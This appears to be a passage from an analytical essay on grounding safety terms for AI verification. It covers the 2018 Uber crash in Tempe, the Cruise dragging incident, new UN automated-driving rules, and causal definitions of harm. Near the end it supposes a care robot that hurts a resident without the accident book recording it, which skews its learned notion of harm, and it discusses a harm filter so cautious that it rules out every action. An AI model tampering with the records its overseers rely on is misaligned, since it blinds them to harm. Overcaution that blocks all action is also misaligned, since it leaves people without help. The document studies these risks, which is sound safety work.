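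The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its account is in the final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and in a technical *Vehicle Automation Report*.

### What each label did

The software classified every object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then usually assigned the object a goal based on the object's class and location on the road. It predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. If the predicted path crossed the car's, the software changed the car's speed or direction.

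| Label | Goal | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| vehicle, in a traffic lane | drive with the traffic | along the lane |
| bicyclist, in a traffic lane | ride with the traffic | along the lane |
| pedestrian, away from a crosswalk | none | possibly across the road, based on observed speed, if the label stayed the same |
| other | none | stationary, and an obstacle only if already in the car's way |

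When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. It treated a woman who had been walking for three seconds as a newly detected object, and usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

### From 5.6 seconds to the impact

The car was travelling north in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit. The woman was walking east, from the driver's left to right, where there was no crosswalk. Radar detected her first. After that the labels came from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

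| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, switching several times | stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
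| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software first predicted that she would be in the car's way. It planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be fully in the car's lane, so the plan no longer worked and the software registered an emergency.

Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. These limits imply that a car keeping to both needs about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. About 2.2 seconds before impact, the Volvo was that far away, but the software had labelled the pedestrian a "bicycle" and predicted a path along the next lane. The car was about 22 metres away when the software registered the emergency.

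The car didn't brake hard even then. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, in which the software held back emergency braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. By then it wouldn't, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact.

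### Two faults in the grounding

The software mislabeled the woman, and, separately, its designers had made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's technical report combines these faults, stating that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. That would make location part of the definition of a pedestrian. The analysis in the NTSB's final report separates the faults, finding that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing mid-block. This fits better with the rest of the technical description, in which the software classifies an object before predicting its path.

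The faults need different repairs. If the software had labelled her a pedestrian throughout, it might have predicted her path from her observed speed, even without a goal. If it had labelled her a pedestrian only now and then, each change of label would have wiped her history, leaving the software with neither a goal nor a history to predict from. Adding the goal of crossing mid-block would not have helped on its own, because the software would have assigned it only to objects it labelled pedestrians. Keeping her history through changes of label would have reduced the effect of both faults.

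Uber had the information to anticipate such a crossing. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. Uber's training course for operators included motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, but its software had no category for people who cross mid-block.

Arizona law requires pedestrians to give way to vehicles when crossing outside a crosswalk, and forbids them to cross outside a crosswalk between adjacent intersections with traffic lights. But it also requires drivers to take care to avoid "any pedestrian on any roadway". Software that accounts for pedestrians only at crosswalks is designed as if everyone followed the crossing rules, so it leaves out people who break them, whom drivers must still take care to avoid.

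### How a proof could have succeeded

An engineer who wanted to prove that the car never hits a pedestrian could write the rule as G ¬(hit ∧ pedestrian), meaning that the car never hits something while labeling it "pedestrian". The log of the crash satisfies this formula because the label at impact was "bicycle".

An auditor would probably notice that problem and ask for the stronger rule G ¬hit, which forbids hitting anything. This formula doesn't depend on whether the woman is classified as a person, a bicycle or an unknown object. The proof could still succeed if the world model moves each object as Uber's software predicted, so that vehicles and bicycles keep to their lanes, unknown objects stay still and nobody sets out across the road between crosswalks. In every run of such a model, the car safely passes the object in the next lane, so the verifier would correctly report that no collision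 is possible in the model.

In Jackson's terms, the false premise is the one about the machine's surroundings. The usual allowance for model error would have helped only if the error estimate had included mid-block crossings. Because the system also uses object classes to predict movement, a safety rule can treat all road users alike and still fail to protect some of them. A car's definition of "pedestrian" has to cover what pedestrians may do next as well as what they look like.

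### The official cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, not the labels. It found that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show at the time. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it.

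The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. In a police test on the same road four days later, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The officer knew what to look for, but 194 metres is nearly twice the distance at which the radar first detected the woman.

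The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

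One finding is that Uber did not adequately manage the known limits of its software, including its inability to classify the woman and predict her path. Developers expect such errors in an experimental system, so they need other safeguards. In late 2017 Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

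Legal responsibility is a separate matter. Ryan et al. (2024) recount in *What's my role?* that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the company settled the family's civil claim out of court.

### Treating unknown objects as people

A conservative grounding would treat any object that might enter the car's path as a person until there is good evidence that it isn't one. In Tempe, the software would then have kept one label for the woman while the sensor readings conflicted, and so kept her tracking history. It would also have had to allow for her walking into the car's lane, rather than assuming that an unknown object stays still. Both changes depend on the designers accepting that people cross the road anywhere.

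A car with this rule would also slow down for false alarms, such as a drifting plastic bag or a sign that the lidar can't identify. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Unnecessary braking can also be dangerous. In the roughly 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not report why, but a car that brakes sharply for no visible reason would make such collisions more likely.

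How disruptive a false alarm is depends on when it happens. When the radar first detected the woman, the car was about 107 metres away and could have stopped with a steady deceleration of about 1.8 metres per second squared, roughly a quarter of Uber's limit, which passengers would have felt as a gentle slowdown. But at that distance, many more harmless objects might still enter the car's path, including every vehicle waiting in a turning lane. A workable rule would slow the car only when there was some evidence that the software was unsure what it had detected. There was such evidence here, because the label switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times in about a second.

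In a later crash, in 2023, a driverless taxi applied the cautious assumption only at the last moment. A human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian, and the taxi, operated by Cruise, then hit her as well. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the taxi's software lost track of her when the Nissan hit her. Only 0.41 seconds before the taxi hit her, it detected "occupied space" ahead, which it was programmed to treat as a pedestrian. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) counts the resulting emergency stop among the things that went right, but also finds that the taxi could physically have stopped in time if it had braked earlier.

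The software had also identified her correctly at first. While she was in the crosswalk in the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated for 2.6 seconds, more than doubling its speed. After the impact, the software misjudged what had happened, and the taxi drove on, dragging her. Labeling her correctly at first and cautiously later did not make up for poor prediction and tracking.

### What Uber changed

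Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then, the software could assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. Uber had also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on, and each car again carried two operators.

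At the NTSB's request, Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. Uber reported that the new version would have classified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The simulation shows that the changes address this crash, but it is weak evidence about others because Uber was testing its own software on a case it already knew.

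The evidence on false alarms is also limited. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for imaginary hazards after it removed the delay. But its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where there is less to misidentify and more time to check. The result doesn't establish how often the same rule would cause unnecessary hard braking at 45 mph, the speed of the car in Tempe.

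### Who defines a road user now

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed the version for countries outside the European system of vehicle approvals. The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for this.

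The version under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The rules will take effect then unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

The rules leave much of the grounding to manufacturers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, quotes a requirement that the driving system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" its driving task. The draft set no numerical performance requirements and prescribed no technology. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) describe a similar approach, which relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring after the vehicle goes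 on sale. A manufacturer therefore chooses the object classes, decides which sensor readings count as a pedestrian and predicts what an unidentified object will do. Auditors and approval authorities can challenge those choices, but the rules contain no numerical standard for judging them.

Government and industry experts negotiate the legal term "Other Road User". At a meeting in May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures, a group that works on the interests of animals in AI, proposed including animals in the definition. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts called the definition critical and asked whether a car would have to respond to insects, which is a legal version of the false-alarm problem. They postponed the question to a working group in Brussels in July, after the June vote on the rules.

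The experts are preparing a guidance document on how to interpret the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it covers the definitions but creates no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) states that the guidance is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules consistently, and scheduled a revised version for a session in September 2026. China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. A manufacturer that sells in both China and Europe will therefore have to convince two sets of authorities that its software recognises the people on the road.

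## "Harm": causal definitions for a formal model

Deciding whether an action harmed somebody requires a view of what would have happened otherwise. If a patient dies after an injection, the injection may have killed her, or the disease may have killed her despite it, and the hospital's records may look the same in both cases. A labelling function assigns predicates to one state at a time, so it would have to label both deaths alike. In 2022, two groups of researchers proposed definitions of harm that use causal models to compare what happened with what could have happened instead. Both definitions require somebody to choose a baseline for the comparison.

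### Causal models and counterfactuals

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that specify how some of them depend on others. Suppose a care robot can lower the rail on a resident's bed. Let R be 1 if the rail is down, E be 1 if the resident is restless, and F be 1 if she falls out of bed. The equation F = R ∧ E means that she falls if the rail is down and she is restless. E is exogenous, meaning its value comes from outside the model, while the equation determines F.

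An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual causes. For example, do(R = 1) means lowering the rail regardless of the robot's normal rule. This differs from observing a lowered rail, because the robot may lower rails only for residents who seem calm. The home's records would then show few falls with the rail down, even though lowering every rail would cause many.

A counterfactual concerns one particular night. Suppose the robot lowered the rail and the resident fell. The equation implies that she was restless (E = 1). Keeping E = 1 and setting R = 0 gives F = 0, so she would not have fallen with the rail up. This answer depends on the equation. If restless residents also climb over raised rails and fall, the right equation is F = E, and the same observations imply that she would have fallen anyway.

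### Harm against a default action

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the counterfactual comparative account, a definition that many philosophers accept. It holds that an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Because "without it" leaves open what would have happened instead, the paper compares the action with a default action, written ā, which whoever asks about harm has to specify.

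They measure the harm that action a caused in context x, when the outcome was y, as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. P is the probability that the default action would have produced y*, given what actually happened, and U is the person's utility, a number that measures how good the result is for her. Because of the maximum with zero, only outcomes in which she would have been better off add to the harm. Averaging h over the possible outcomes of an action gives its expected harm, which a planner can compute before acting.

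The paper's main example is a disease from which half of all patients recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are equal, but Richens and colleagues say doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived.

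To calculate the harm, they assume three hidden, independent factors determine each patient's outcome. Half of the patients are robust and recover without treatment, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. Among 1,000 patients, that gives the following groups.

| Patients | Number | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robust, not allergic | 400 | live | live | live |
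| robust, allergic | 100 | live | live | die |
| not robust, not resistant, not allergic | 240 | die | live | live |
| not robust, not resistant, allergic | 60 | die | live | die |
| not robust, resistant, not allergic | 160 | die | die | live |
| not robust, resistant, allergic | 40 | die | die | die |

Suppose the default is no treatment, and survival has a utility of 1 and death 0. Treatment 1 causes no harm, since everyone who dies after it would also have died untreated. Treatment 2 kills the 100 robust patients who are allergic to it, so its expected harm is 0.1. If a patient has already died after treatment 2, the expected harm to her is 0.5, because half of the 200 patients who died after it were robust.

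Richens and colleagues prove that the expected benefit of an action minus its expected harm equals its gain in expected utility over the default. For example, suppose treatment 1 saves 300 patients and harms none, while treatment 2 saves 400 and harms 100. Both have a net gain of 300, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. To make the agent averse to harm, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility. The agent then prefers treatment 1 for any λ above zero.

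The same method was also tried on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on data from randomised trials. With a λ of 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A dose somewhat below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90 per cent and lose only 2 per cent of the drug's effect.

Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another example, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant averse to variation in the return never chooses the certain $10, because the market's fluctuations remain. If its aversion is strong enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant averse to harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never cancels the investment, and takes the $10 if its aversion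 is strong enough.

The paper proves that giving a bad score to certain combinations of action and outcome, such as a death after treatment 2, is not enough to ground "harm" in every environment. For any score that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make an agent with that score choose a needlessly harmful action. The proof assumes that the person cares to some extent about outcomes and that the agent has at least two options besides the default. Suppose, for example, that the two drugs swapped their effects, so that treatment 1 caused the allergic reactions. Both survival rates would still be 80 per cent, so retraining on survival data wouldn't reveal the swap, and the penalty on deaths after treatment 2 would push the agent towards the drug that now kills robust patients. The theorem shows that such a change exists,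 but not how likely it is.

### Harm against a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) replaced the default action with a default utility. They wanted a definition regulators could use, because the EU's draft AI Act mentioned harm more than 25 times and stakeholders had asked for a definition. Their models include an outcome variable O, a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility d. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions.

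- H1: the utility of the actual outcome is below d.
- H2: there is an alternative action such that choosing the actual action rather than the alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if the action also meets condition H3, which requires that the alternative would really have led to an outcome no worse than the actual one. Harm and strict harm usually coincide.

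For the same patients, let survival have a utility of 1, death 0, and the default d be 1. A patient is then harmed if she dies and another available option would have saved her. With either treatment, 200 patients die, 160 of whom the other treatment would have saved. Under this reading each treatment harms 160 patients, whereas Richens and colleagues count none harmed by treatment 1 and 100 by treatment 2.

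Richens and colleagues object to measuring a drug's harm against the best option, because medicine normally measures it against a placebo. If treatment 1 fails a patient whom treatment 2 would have saved, doctors call treatment 1 less effective for her, not harmful. Richens and colleagues grant that a comparison with the best option could suit a doctor who knows each patient's hidden factors and can always choose the right drug.

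The definition by Beckers and colleagues can also lead to the other answer. They allow the default utility to vary with the context, so it could be whatever the patient would have had without treatment. A patient who was going to die anyway then has a default of 0, H1 fails for her, and the counts become zero and 100 again. The count for treatment 1 also becomes zero if treatment 2 is removed from the list of options, for instance because the hospital does not stock it. The result therefore depends on both the default and the list of actions in the model.

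Dalrymple and colleagues use the same structure in an appendix where they suggest a starting point for safety specifications. This structure includes a default utility as part of the model and an alternative event that would have led to a better outcome. A verifier could check a bound on harm in this sense against a world model, but only after someone had supplied the default.

### When a doctor withholds the drug

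Suppose clinical guidelines require treatment 1, but a doctor gives the patient nothing and the patient dies. If the default is to do nothing, the doctor's action matches the default, so the harm is zero. If the default is standard care, the harm is 0.6, because treatment 1 would have saved 300 of the 500 patients who die untreated.

Most people would probably choose standard care as the baseline here, because the doctor has a duty to treat. Richens and colleagues compare this case with that of a passer-by who also leaves a patient untreated but has no such duty. They use doing nothing as the passer-by's baseline, so the harm is zero. The difference comes from the duties of the people involved, which the causal model does not contain. Neither the word "harm" in a safety rule nor the equations determine which baseline the writer meant.

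Philosophers call this the problem of omission, or of failing to benefit. In a standard example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the simple counterfactual account counts Batman's decision as harm. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by setting the default utility to Robin's utility without the clubs. But if Batman is a professional golfer who has bought his caddy Robin new clubs every season for years, they set the default to Robin's utility with the clubs, so Robin is harmed. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Richens and colleagues use default actions in the same way. Alice does not harm Bob by keeping her clubs, but a shop clerk who fails to hand over clubs that Bob has paid for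 does.

The table below shows how many of 1,000 patients each choice harms under four defaults, calculated from the groups above. The first three are default actions, and the last is a default utility of 1, with all three options available.

| Given to all patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no treatment | 0 | 300 | 400 | 460 |
| treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
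| treatment 2 | 100 | 160 | 0 | 160 |

A specification might permit an action only if it harms at most 5 per cent of patients. With no treatment as the default, a verifier would approve either treatment 1 or leaving everyone untreated. It would approve only treatment 1 if that were the default, only treatment 2 if that were the default, and nothing if survival were the default utility.

Under the definition by Richens and colleagues, an action that matches the default causes zero harm. Beckers and colleagues object with the example of a doctor who correctly prescribes a standard drug, to which the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. They argue that the doctor clearly harmed the patient, yet the definition gives zero if the default is the standard drug. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, not a judgement that an action is morally right.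 Someone who asks whether the drug itself was harmful should compare it with no treatment. That resolves the example, but it means that whoever writes the specification must know which question the rule's writers had in mind.

In its May 2026 thesis, the British research programme Safeguarded AI writes specifications relative to a counterfactual in which the system does nothing. With this baseline, designers don't have to agree on what the system owes to whom. But under it, a care robot that ignores a fallen resident causes no harm, so a rule against harm would not require it to help. "Nothing" also needs a definition in some states. For a robot halfway through lifting a resident, it could mean holding her in the air, lowering her or letting go.

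### Pre-emption and lesser evils

Some objections concern causation more than the default. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed to replace it with better-behaved notions. One of his counterexamples is a case of pre-emption. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, and the simple counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

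Beckers and colleagues answer with a more detailed model that distinguishes between death by heart attack and death by cannonball. Batman dies if either happens, and the cannonball can kill him only if his heart is still beating. Under their definition of causation, the analyst can hold some variables at their actual values while changing the action. The cannonball did not actually kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. So the heart attack caused his death, and if the default utility is that of being alive, it also harmed him.

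Richens and colleagues handle similar cases by counting only some of the causal paths from an action to its outcome. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. To measure the direct harm Alice did, they ignore the effect of her theft on Eve's behaviour. They therefore assume that Eve would not have robbed Bob even if Alice had left him alone, in which case he would still have his clubs.

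Richens and colleagues do not think that one choice of causal paths is always right. In one story, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2 from him. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him so that he dies without pain. The two stories have the same causal model with different variable names, yet people tend to think that Alice harmed Bob in the first but not in the second. Richens and colleagues conclude that "did Alice harm Bob?" can be a question about either the direct effect of her action or its total effect, and that the answers can differ.

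Beckers and colleagues consider this freedom a weakness, since a modeller could pick the paths that give the desired result. Their own definition removes the choice by counting an action as a cause if holding some set of actual facts fixed makes it one. Richens and colleagues find this too permissive. They describe an officer who sees one of his soldiers drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch the river. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. With the first sharpshooter's inaction held fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way.

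A definition of harm based on a default utility can also miss a harm that somebody else repairs. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals money from him, and his colleague Eve replaces it. If the default is that Bob has $1, his final utility is not below the default, so H1 fails and Alice did no harm under this definition. Richens and colleagues use this example against the definition, since their own path-specific measure counts the full amount of the theft. A company's specification would miss the same kind of harm if it measured only customers' final balances after refunds.

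The example most directly useful to regulators is a self-driving car that finds a stationary vehicle in its lane. The car will hit it in 8 seconds, but its design gives the driver 10 seconds to respond to an alert, so it steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, the driver. If the model has only the options "do nothing" and "steer into the fence", Beckers and colleagues find that the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because hitting the stationary vehicle would have injured him far worse. The manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

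Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he could have avoided both by swerving into the oncoming lane and back. Adding that third option makes the harm strict if he is as good a driver as he claims. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute, but their model shows that it is about whether alerting Bob was a real option, which engineers and courts can investigate. In an automated check, however, whoever wrote the model chooses the options, and that is likely to be the manufacturer.

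### What a clinical trial can establish

Both definitions require knowledge of how a patient would have fared under a treatment she did not receive. A trial cannot observe this directly, because each patient receives one treatment or the other. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critique with almost the same title as the paper by Richens and colleagues, points out that a randomised trial reveals the outcomes under each treatment separately but not how they are paired in the same people, so it can only give limits. If 50 per cent of patients survive without treatment and 80 per cent with it, the share of all patients whom the treatment kills but who would have survived without it could be anywhere between zero and 20 per cent. Treatments 1 and 2 fall in the same range, so a cautious verifier that used the upper limit would refuse both.

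The critique contrasts counterfactual harm with "interventionist" harm, which it defines in terms of utility and which does not depend on the joint distribution of the two outcomes. That makes the measure easier to estimate, but any measure based only on the separate survival rates gives the two treatments the same score unless doctors can tell in advance which patients are robust or allergic. In this example, observing one more variable, whether a patient is allergic, would help patients more than a better definition of harm. With an allergy test, doctors could give treatment 2 to everyone who is not allergic and treatment 1 to the rest, and 960 of the 1,000 patients would survive.

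The critique takes the existing standard of care as its baseline, the opposite of the choice in the Safeguarded AI thesis. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares actions in pairs. If one action has better average results than another, its harm rate is the proportion of individuals who would have done better with the other, and its harm value is the expected loss. Treatment 2 raises survival by 30 percentage points over no treatment but still has a harm rate of 10 per cent. The paper applies these measures at each step of a sequence of decisions, such as a course of treatment. Comparing pairs avoids the need for a single default, but a safety rule would still have to specify which comparisons count.

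Another difficulty is whose causal model to use. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI system's expected causal harm relative to the system's internal model. The measure takes a case where a baseline decision led to a harmless outcome and estimates what another decision would have led to in the same situation. For a patient who recovered untreated, the expected harm of treatment 2 would be 0.2. A system that had never learned about the allergy could calculate zero, so treatment 2 would be harmless according to its model.

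### Harm as an uncertain variable

Alternatively, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) leave the definition of harm open in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They represent harm as a variable H that is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Each theory, a complete hypothesis about how the world produces observations, specifies what H depends on. The system keeps many theories and assigns each a posterior probability. This is proportional to the theory's prior, its probability before any data, multiplied by the probability that it gave to the data.

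The approach can be explained with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions of harm fails if the others outvote the member who is right. Relying on the member who predicts the most harm is always safe, but a single far-fetched theory could then block every action. The method therefore relies on the most pessimistic theory among those that remain plausible.

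One of the paper's results assumes that observations are independent and come from the same source, and that the theories all predict different data. It shows that, after enough observations, the true probability of harm is at most the probability given by the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. The paper does not specify how many observations are enough, and an AI agent's observations are rarely independent because they depend on its earlier choices.

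A further result does not need independence. The designers rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keep a theory in the plausible set if it has at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability given by any theory in the set. For example, if the true theory had a prior of 0.2 and the designers wanted 95 per cent confidence, they would need an α below 0.01. The guarantee fails if no theory in the collection is true, and the designers cannot know the true theory's prior, because they do not know which theory is true.

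The disagreement about defaults can illustrate the method. Suppose three theories agree about the disease and differ only in how they define harm. The first, with a posterior of 0.5, defines harm relative to no treatment. The second, with a posterior of 0.3, defines it relative to treatment 1. The third, with a posterior of 0.2, counts as harm every death that an available option would have prevented. All three stay in the plausible set for α = 0.01, and the numbers in the earlier table give these probabilities of harm for a patient.

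| Action | Average over theories | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|
| no treatment | 18.2% | 46% |
| treatment 1 | 3.2% | 16% |
| treatment 2 | 13.0% | 16% |

With a limit of 5 per cent, the average would allow treatment 1, while the cautious bound would rule out every option, including doing nothing, which has the highest bound of all. Refusing to act is safe if inaction cannot do harm, but under one plausible meaning of "harm" it can. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

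The researchers tested the bounds on a gambling problem with ten levers. Each lever pays a random amount around its own average, which the agent has to learn by pulling levers. If a payment exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so seeking high payments is dangerous. A hidden string of ten binary digits determines the averages, which gives 1,024 theories. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls for each setting. The comparisons included a filter that used the average over theories and one that was given the true theory.

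When α was close to 0, the filter based on the plausible set rejected almost every pull, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few pulls and explosions were frequent. For levers with a true explosion probability of 0.5, it usually underestimated the danger when α was large. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the simple average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The experiment therefore supports the logic of the bound more than its usefulness. It also doesn't test uncertainty about the meaning of harm, because every theory defined "explosion" as a payment above a fixed number.

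Bengio and colleagues note that the method does not require developers to write down a safety constraint, but it does require a process that produces information about harm. They leave that process to future work. Such a process creates a risk that the agent will alter the record. In a care home, for example, the evidence might be an accident book. Under one theory, H is 1 when a resident is hurt; under another, H is 1 when the book records that a resident was hurt. As long as staff write down every accident, both theories predict the same data, so the data cannot show which is right.

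If the robot then finds a way to hurt someone without an entry in the book, the second theory fits the data better, because the data come from the book. Learning would then push the system towards the wrong meaning of harm. The paper's partial remedy is to act before this happens. With a small enough α, the plausible set very probably contains both theories until the record first fails. The cautious bound can then stop the first attempt, provided someone has included a theory about real accidents that also counts tampering with the book as harmful.

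### Whether harm can be specified completely

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argued that a complete specification of harm for an AI system is impossible. A short summary of the research, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), states the theorem. Let O be the truth about harm in each situation and I the system's specification. The entropy of O, written H(O), is the average uncertainty about it, measured in bits, and has no connection with the variable H above. The mutual information I(O; I) is the number of bits by which knowing the specification reduces that uncertainty. The theorem is that

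I(O; I) < H(O)

whenever harm is external to the specification and H(O) is greater than zero, meaning that harm is ambiguous or depends on context. According to Young, it holds for any learning algorithm and any amount of data.

Mutual information can never exceed entropy, but the claim that it is always strictly smaller needs support. Positive entropy does not guarantee this. For example, a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and an accurate written record of the result contains that whole bit. The inequality is strict only if knowing the specification leaves some uncertainty about harm. Young derives this from the assumption that harm is external, which the summary supports by appealing to philosophers such as Putnam and Quine. Readers who accept that no set of rules can exhaust the meaning of "harm" already accept most of the conclusion, and the theorem gives other readers little reason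 to accept it.

Even if the theorem is right, a safe specification is still possible, because the gap can be arbitrarily small and the theorem does not distinguish between kinds of mistake. Suppose a system can take 100 equally common actions, of which 20 are harmful. One specification forbids 30 actions, including all 20 harmful ones. Another forbids 19 of the harmful actions and nothing else. The first captures about 62 per cent of the information about harm and the second about 89 per cent, but only the first prevents every harmful action. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of how well a system is aligned, and here it ranks the less safe specification higher. A conservative grounding deliberately gives up information about harmless cases, and under the theorem that loss is a defect.

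*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) examines how much information a safe specification needs, which is closer to a designer's problem. It proves a lower limit on the information an AI system's stated reward must carry about the true one for the system's performance to stay above a safety threshold. The limit depends partly on how reliably a well-informed agent could bring about each outcome. The proof assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing how bad a burned left hand is reveals nothing about a burned right hand. Human judgements of harm have much more structure than that, and a specification that used that structure might need far less information than the theorem requires.

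Young also suggests estimating the entropy of "harm" from how often people disagree about medical and driving dilemmas. Some of that disagreement would come from unstated defaults. For example, people would probably agree more about whether someone harmed a patient by not treating her if they were told whether that person was her doctor.

Given these limitations, Young proposes relying partly on hardware that restricts a machine's speed, force and reach whatever its software does, much as a circuit breaker trips at a certain current. A verifier can check these restrictions without a definition of harm. They could prevent a care robot from crushing someone, but they would not make it call for help when a resident stops breathing.

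## "Consent": the ticked box and the consent string in European law

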